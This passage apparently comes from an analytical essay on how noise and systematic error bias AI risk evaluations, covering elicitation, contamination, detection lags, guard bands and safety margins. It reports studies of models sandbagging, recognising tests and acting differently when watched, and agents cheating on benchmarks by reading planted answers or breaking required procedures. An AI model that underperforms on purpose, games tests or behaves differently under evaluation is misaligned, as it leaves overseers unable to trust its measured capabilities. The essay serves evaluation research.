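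McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets of tokens, the units of text that models process. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate the newest models the most, which would make the capability trend look too flat. On the institute's hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an older case with a large gap. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities on one test, but with better tools it exploited 71% in a single attempt.

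Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to measure. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), earlier studies have shown that leading models can underperform selectively when told to, and that some do so without being told. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained models to hide at least 10 points of ability on at least one task. The experiment set that minimum, so it doesn't show how much ability ordinary models hide. Psychologists can catch faking on a multiple-choice test when a person scores well below chance, because that person must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead, so this check could miss them.

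Models can often recognise when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when tested. Li and colleagues note that awareness could bias results either way, since a model might behave well because it detects that it is being watched or badly because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

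Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested mostly suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. When Anthropic's engineers reduced this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by altering its internal activity, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that such alterations may also directly weaken a model's tendency to refuse, in which case some or all of the change in behaviour would not come from reduced awareness.

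A model's behavior also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that someone was testing its abilities than when it thought someone was testing its limits. A model that thinks its abilities are being tested could therefore look more dangerous than it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a task itself makes a model suspicious, the same task would do so in real use, so the test can still be representative.

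No one has measured how much overlooked threat routes affect risk estimates. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators cannot test for dangers they haven't thought of. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify a biological threat that people would miss.

### Systematic errors that make risk look too high

A test is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding six tests to a small model's training data raised its average score on them by 10.8 points. This contamination was deliberate, and accidental contamination may raise scores less.

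*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests for contamination in 47 public models by comparing their scores on original and reworded questions, with a clean model as the baseline. The median difference was zero, and 95% of the differences were at most 3.5 points. In the example, a difference of 3.5 points would make the harm estimate too high by a factor of 1.4, and the largest difference, 16.4 points, would make it too high by a factor of about 5. Recent leading models could differ, because the public models were mostly from 2024 or earlier and the check misses models that have also memorised the reworded questions.

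Contamination that raises every score equally shifts the fitted line but leaves its slope unchanged. It still biases a threshold decision, because it moves every model closer to the threshold.

Cheating may now matter more than contamination. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current AI agents difficult tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. These rates don't show how much cheating inflates scores, because they include failed attempts and ordinary tests may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The study also found that earlier models cheated less, so undetected cheating could make the capability trend look steeper than it is.

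Audits of ordinary tests give more direct evidence. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that auditors found cheating in 11 of 90 runs on PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents train other models. The same rate of cheating on a pass-or-fail test would raise scores by at most 12 points, which is about as much as the largest average gains from better elicitation. Precautions can help limit cheating. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four of the agent tests its developer used were open to cheating, and that the developer found no significant cheating by its own models after removing the leaked answers.

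Counting successes in which an agent broke the rules doesn't always make a risk estimate too high. Cao, Driouich and Thomas, cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), found that agents had violated the required procedure in 27 to 78% of reported successes. Copying an answer doesn't show that an agent can do the task, but completing the task by ignoring a restriction does, and an attacker wouldn't mind the violation.

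### When tests lag behind capability

Developers may also lack tests that are hard enough for the newest models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens then. They place every model on a scale of danger from 0 to 10. Evaluators estimate a model's level as the highest level at which any test detects a danger. If tests detect dangers at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than d is:

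P(shortfall > d) = e^(−kd)

The average shortfall settles at 1/k. If k varies along the scale, the area under the rate curve replaces kd.

In the first example, the threshold is level 5 and the danger of new models rises by one level per time step. With a high detection rate, evaluators notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. If the detection rate is a quarter as high, they take 1.5 steps and have almost a 10% chance of not noticing it before danger reaches level 10.

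Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have few tests above level 6, so the detection rate there drops to 0.1. The chance of missing the crossing rises from almost zero to about 10% in the well-tested case, and from about 10% to 40% in the other. The shortfall also starts to grow, and by their formula it rises from an average of 0.5 at level 6 to 3.6 at level 10 even in the well-tested case. They argue that competition could cause such a drop in detection if developers fund tests early on and then cut back to release models faster. Estimates would be accurate at first, so people might not notice the problem until models had outgrown the tests.

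The model can only produce estimates that are too low, because it assumes that tests never raise false alarms. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the assumption. Doing so could make the estimates too high instead, since a single false alarm on a hard test would determine the estimate. If evaluators ran ten tests above a model's true level, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, they would overstate its danger 18% of the time.

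The direction of the error also depends on the method of analysis. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluators who run short of money and drop the hardest tasks first. A weighted average of success rates detected a threshold crossing late or not at all. A fitted curve of the kind METR uses showed no such delay, but the simulated models followed exactly the kind of curve that this method fits. In METR's real data, noise in the task lengths probably makes the best models' 50% horizons too long, so a fitted curve can avoid the delay but overestimate what those models can do.

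### Should analysts presume that noise hides risk?

People who think ignoring noise makes risk estimates too low can point to flattened slopes, to tests with no successes, and to the way uncertainty raises expected harm when the harm curve is steep. They can also cite Barnett and Thiergart's point that success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure doesn't show that it can't. Evaluations therefore give a lower bound on ability.

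The bound holds only if the success was real, so cheating, contamination and grading mistakes can all invalidate it. Also, one success in 30 attempts shows that a model can do a task once, but many risk models require an estimate of how often it succeeds.

People who think noisy alarms overstate risk point first to how rare dangerous models and failures are. In the running example, 61% of the models that score above the threshold are actually below it, and 92% of the grader's flags are false. Analysts also tend to estimate risk in detail after a worrying result, so the scores they use are likely to have benefited from more good luck than average. But much of that apparent luck disappears when the comparison group accounts for progress between generations.

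It seems better to presume that an estimate of a frontier model's capability is too low, mainly because of under-elicitation and a shortage of hard tests. Noise by itself gives little reason to expect an error in either direction. The presumption that the estimate is too low is weakest for agent tests that nobody has audited for cheating. When an automated grader measures a failure rate below about 1%, it seems better to presume that the estimate is too high until people have checked a sample of the grader's flags.

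### What data would settle the direction

For an elicited mapping, an analyst doesn't need to know the exact reliability to tell whether ignoring noise makes the risk estimate too high or too low. They do need the harm slope and the comparison group's mean and spread, which they can estimate from past forecasts of models' scores. In the running example, the plug-in estimate for a score of 2 is too high if the comparison group's mean is below 1.25 and too low if it is above 1.25.

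A fitted slope requires repeated scores from different tasks and judges, and a check on whether the judges' errors are related to the measure of harm. An automated grader requires human labels for a sample of both the outputs it cleared and those it flagged.

To compare noise with systematic error, evaluators could rerun part of the test with a much larger budget, reword some of the questions and read the records of successful runs for signs of cheating. Each check measures how many points an error adds to or subtracts from the score. Evaluators can then simulate the whole procedure by drawing true capabilities, adding the measured errors and comparing the resulting risk estimates with the true risks, which are known in the simulation. This accounts for errors that partly cancel each other out, which correcting each one separately would miss.

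The most direct evidence would come from comparing forecasts with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, their predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, their method was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They also used the same automated graders before and after release. A grader's false alarms would raise both rates, so the two could agree closely and both be far too high. Human checks on the observed rates would reveal this. For catastrophic harms there may be no observed rate to check, so analysts would have to test their methods on milder failures and assume the errors are similar.

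## What the direction of the bias means for safety margins

A developer who uses a safety margin acts before a score reaches the level they consider dangerous. If the capability threshold is 2, they might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 1.5. Fewer dangerous models then go without the extra safeguards, but the developer also requires them for more harmless ones.

A safety margin guards against error in only one direction. It works well for random error, which could have pushed a particular score either way. If an analyst knows that an estimate is biased and by how much, correcting the estimate is better than using a margin, because a margin can push in the same direction as the bias. For example, an automated grader that reports eleven times the true failure rate already makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and a stricter limit on the reported rate would make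 the assessment even more overcautious.

### Guard bands

Factories have the same problem when they check parts against a specification with imperfect instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), uses the term "guard band" for the gap between the specified limit and the limit used in testing. Passing a bad part is a false acceptance, and failing a good one is a false rejection. In AI evaluation, the equivalent errors are missing a model's crossing of a capability threshold and reporting a crossing that hasn't happened.

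Without a guard band, a part that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. A common choice is a guard band of two standard errors, which limits the chance of a false acceptance to 2.3% if the errors are normally distributed.

In one of the guide's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors a factory makes are outside the specification. With a narrow guard band, inspectors accept 84 of the 100, and only about one of those is bad. But 7 of the 16 they reject (44%) are good. With a wider guard band, they would accept fewer bad resistors but reject more good ones. To reduce both mistakes, the factory would have to measure more precisely or make better resistors.

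A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar gun has a standard error of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Calculating the margin

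Suppose a developer in the running example will clear a model only if there is at most a 5% chance that its true capability exceeds 2. Among models with the same score, true capability has a standard deviation s of 0.5. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean for that score can be at most 2 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.18. With m for the comparison group's mean and r for the reliability, this gives:

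highest passing score = m + (2 − 1.645s − m) / r

The result depends on the choice of comparison group (for the precise forecast, r is 0.43 and s is 0.38):

| Comparison group | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest passing score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier models | 0 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Precise trend forecast | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Rough trend forecast | 1.5 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
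| None | – | – | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The margin in the last row is the simplest to calculate, since it is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the noise. It is almost the same as the margin for the rough trend forecast, so a developer with no good comparison group could reasonably use it. It would be too small if the trend forecast were already past the threshold. For example, with a forecast of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest passing score would be 0.74.

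The 5% applies to a model that scores exactly at the limit. Models with lower scores are less likely to be dangerous, so the share of dangerous models among all those that pass is much smaller. Among 10,000 models from the old group, lowering the limit from 2 to 1.57 reduces the dangerous models missed from 67 to 25 but increases the harmless ones stopped from 255 to 667. Running two tests and stopping any model that scores above 2 on either one also misses 25 dangerous models but stops only 453 harmless ones, because the second test adds information, unlike a safety margin.

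The limit stops more harmless models when new models are near the threshold. If a generation matches the rough trend forecast, 31% of its models truly exceed 2, but a limit of 1.07 stops 65% of the generation, and just over half of the stopped models are harmless. Averaging three independent tests would raise the reliability to 0.9 and the limit to 1.48, so the developer would stop 51% of the models and still meet the 5% rule.

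#### Where the 5% comes from

The permitted chance should depend on how bad the two mistakes are. If clearing a dangerous model is L times as costly as stopping a harmless one, the expected costs are equal when the chance of danger is:

permitted chance = 1 / (1 + L)

A 5% limit therefore implies that a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false one. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, Finkel makes the same calculation for regulators who use the 95th percentile of a risk estimate.

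| Cost of a missed crossing relative to a false one | Permitted chance | Limit, all earlier models | Limit, rough trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.67 | 2.17 |
| 4 times | 20% | 2.11 | 1.61 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.12 | 0.62 |

Some of these limits are above the threshold. A high score is partly luck, so a developer who considered both mistakes equally bad would not act on a score of 2.1. A developer who uses no margin and acts at exactly 2 is treating a missed crossing as about five times as bad as a false alarm if the model belongs with all earlier models, but only 1.5 times as bad if it belongs with the trend forecast. Few people who worry about catastrophic misuse would accept a ratio as low as 1.5.

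The calculation treats every missed crossing as equally harmful. In the example, harm rises steeply with capability, so a more complete calculation would weight each possible capability level by its harm.

### What a margin on the score leaves uncorrected

A margin based on the noise in one model's score does not correct a flattened harm slope, which matters when a developer uses the slope to set the threshold. Suppose the developer will accept up to 20.1 times the harm of an average model, which corresponds to a true capability of 2. With the fitted slope of 1.125 instead of the true 1.5, they would set the threshold at 2.67. A margin that allows a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold, with the rough trend forecast as the comparison group, would then give a score limit of 1.96. A model with that score has a 38% chance of exceeding the correct threshold of 2.

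The gap also widens as models improve. If the acceptable harm corresponds to a true capability of 4, the flattened slope puts the threshold at 5.33, so the error doubles from 0.67 to 1.33. A margin based on the noise in the scores stays the same size, because that noise hasn't changed.

Raising the score before estimating harm has a similar weakness, because it gives the least protection for the most capable models. Suppose an analyst adds 0.95 to every score and then applies the fitted slope. For a model whose score equals its true capability, the harm estimate is twice the true value at a capability of 1, about right at 2.85, and too low by a factor of 2.2 at 5.

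Systematic errors also need their own correction. OIML assumes that users of its method have already corrected for the significant systematic effects they know about, but AI evaluators often haven't. If poor elicitation lowers a model's measured ability by 0.8 units (the shortfall of about 12 points discussed in the previous section), a model that scores 1.07 has a 48% chance of being over the threshold instead of 5%.

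### How cautious inputs multiply

Analysts can also build in caution by choosing a high value for every uncertain input. The combined result can be far more cautious than any single choice. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) calls this effect "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety".

Suppose harm is the product of three independent factors. Each has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed) with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of each factor is e^1.645, or 5.2. An analyst who multiplies the three 95th percentiles gets 139.

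It is unlikely that all three factors will be this high at once. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, so the true 95th percentile of harm is e^(1.645 × 1.73), or 17.3. The analyst's figure is eight times higher and lies near the 99.8th percentile. For n such factors, each with a logarithmic standard deviation of σ, the 95th percentile is overstated by:

ratio = e^(1.645σ(n − √n))

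*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two measures of this effect, the ratio and the percentile that the analyst's figure actually reaches. Cullen found that caution compounds dramatically in some cases and much less in others. The table suggests two reasons for the difference.

| Inputs, each set at its 95th percentile | Ratio to the true 95th percentile | Percentile reached |
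|---|---|---|
| Three independent factors | 8 | 99.8 |
| Four independent factors | 27 | 99.95 |
| Five independent factors | 94 | 99.99 |
| Three factors with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 2.5 | 97.8 |
| Three independent factors, one much more uncertain (σ = 2, 0.3 and 0.3) | 2.5 | 98.2 |

SaferAI's basic formula for AI misuse multiplies four factors. These factors share much of their uncertainty, so choosing a cautious value for each one adds less extra caution to the result than the second row implies. If the factors were perfectly correlated, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of harm.

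### The argument over environmental risk

Environmental regulators have argued about this since the 1980s. Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). The agency's assessors made a cautious choice at almost every step, such as assuming that factories ran at full capacity or that people spent their whole lives at the most polluted spot. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each one at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

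Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that some risks were exaggerated more than others, which distorted priorities. Regulators could spend heavily on a small risk with a very cautious estimate while neglecting a larger one with a more realistic estimate, which might leave people less safe. The EPA gave high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant based on emission figures about five times higher than its final ones. The political appointees who set policy usually saw only the upper estimate, so they couldn't tell how much caution it already included.

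Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, found that the EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs did across 141 hazardous waste sites in the agency's Superfund clean-up programme. With average inputs, clean-up would have become optional at over 40% of the sites that required it. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, by staff of two private firms, argues that the EPA's guidance led to much more protection than the agency's target, which was to keep the risk below a set level for all but 5 to 10% of the exposed population.

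Finkel defended cautious inputs in 1989, while agreeing that uneven caution can distort priorities. Regulators might compare an estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with one that has a 1 in 10 chance, without knowing that the chances differ. But Finkel thought critics exaggerated how much caution compounds. Some reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the result has a chance of only 0.05⁵, about 1 in 3 million. That figure counts only cases in which all five inputs are too low, but one or two inputs that are far too low can be enough to make the result too low. With the five lognormal factors in the table, the chance is about 1 in 8,500.

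Finkel also notes that the average of a skewed distribution can be far above its median. In one example, the median is 10, the average is 36.5 and the 95th percentile is 141. A "best estimate" of 10 would be much too low for a regulator concerned with expected harm. This argument does less to justify compounding, because in the three-factor example, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives a figure 31 times the average product of 4.5.

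Finkel's best point for AI is that assumptions meant to be cautious may not be. Regulators usually assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, which most experts considered pessimistic at low doses. For vinyl chloride, however, a line based mainly on high-dose experiments gave a potency nine times lower than one based on low doses, because the body's processing of the chemical levels off at high doses. An AI analyst who uses a flattened harm slope and adds caution elsewhere could make the same mistake. Cautious steps may also make up for risks that the assessment leaves out, although they will be the right size only by luck.

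Some members of a National Academies committee wanted the EPA to give scientific plausibility and caution equal weight when judging its default assumptions. That seems sensible for AI too, where many inputs rest on little data. But *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* reports that people overreact to novel threats, which can divert resources from larger, known ones.

### What AI rules and frameworks require

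The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign it to incorporate a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The safety margin requirement is in Measure 4.1 of the chapter on safety and security, which also requires developers to first define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

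The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for three kinds of uncertainty. Risks may change after the assessment, for instance because the model improves. The assessment itself may be wrong, and the examples given are under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Safeguards may fail or be bypassed. Measure 7.2 requires developers to give details of their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

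Measure 4.1 doesn't set a size for the margin, require a particular chance of error or mention random error in scores. A developer could still account for noise under historical accuracy by recording how much scores changed when it repeated earlier tests. But Measure 3.4 allows purely qualitative risk estimates such as "moderate", and it is hard to see how the AI Office could check whether the margin for such an estimate was large enough. It would help if developers had to report the standard error of each important score and the chance that they would miss a crossing with their chosen margin.

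Company frameworks have used margins less formally. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, describes early-warning evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The original version included this buffer because a model could improve between rounds of testing. This margin covers growth in true capability, and evaluation noise would require an additional one.

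Developers have also applied stricter safeguards because they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent that July, both over biological risks. Neither company had concluded that its model was definitely over the threshold, and neither justified its decision by giving a probability that it was. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 4% chance of being over the threshold or a 52% chance, which are the results for scores of 1.0 and 2.2 when using the rough trend forecast. Taken literally, the rule would apply to almost every model, since no finite test can bring the chance to zero. In practice, it works as a safety margin, but nobody outside the company knows how large that margin is.

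These precautionary decisions probably compensate for some noise, along with under-elicitation and much else. Without figures, we can't tell whether the caution is enough or whether the company has already counted it elsewhere.

### Correct first, or rely on caution?

A developer could correct each estimate for noise and then add one margin, sized according to the losses from overestimating and from underestimating the risk. Alternatively, they could leave the estimates uncorrected and rely on cautious inputs throughout.

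With a single margin, other people can see how much caution there is and argue about it. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to keep the science of estimating a risk separate from the politics of deciding what to do about it, and a single margin comes closest to doing that. It also gives developers a reason to test better, since a more precise score needs a smaller margin. Cautious inputs can discourage testing. Finkel notes that if a regulator uses only the animal study with the highest risk, a company has almost no reason to pay for another study. A developer that had to report the highest of all its test scores would have the same reason to stop testing.

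The best argument for relying on caution is that analysts seldom know how reliable their scores are, which makes corrections unstable. Correcting for noise alone can also remove an error that happened to offset under-elicitation. Finkel doubts that scaling back cautious assumptions would free the process of value judgements, because choosing any single figure to represent an uncertain risk involves judging which errors are worse.

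The effect of uncertainty about reliability depends on the decision, and for a threshold test it is surprisingly small. With the rough trend forecast, the highest passing score is 0.60 if reliability is 0.6 and 1.48 if it is 0.9. But if the developer considers 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 equally likely and averages the chances of danger, the limit that gives a 5% chance of danger is about 1.02, compared with 1.07 for a known reliability of 0.75. A developer can therefore correct for noise and set a sensible margin with only a rough idea of the reliability.

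Estimates of harm from much more capable models are another matter. Suppose the fitted slope is 1.125, and a model from a later generation, with an average true capability of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, scores 4.5. The cautious analyst leaves the slope alone but adds 0.95 to the score, which gives a harm multiplier of 460. The correct figure depends on the reliability:

| Reliability | True harm slope | Correct harm multiplier | Cautious estimate of 460 |
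|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 282 | 1.6 times too high |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 938 | 2.0 times too low |
| 0.6 | 1.88 | 6,410 | 14 times too low |

If the three reliabilities are equally likely, the correct expected multiplier is the average of their multipliers, about 2,540. The supposedly cautious estimate is less than a fifth of that. But 84% of the average comes from the lowest reliability, so a small change in the probability the analyst assigns to it would change the result a lot. Neither approach gives a trustworthy number here, and the uncorrected one is more dangerous because it looks cautious.

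Correcting for noise first and then adding one margin seems better for threshold decisions, where it needs little extra information. For harm estimates, the analyst should correct for noise using a range of plausible reliabilities and publish all the results. Cautious defaults make sense for inputs with no data, such as how many criminals would use a new tool, provided the analyst also reports the result with average values. Retesting the older models would probably help more than arguing about the size of the margin, because ruling out a reliability of 0.6 would remove the highest multiplier in the table.
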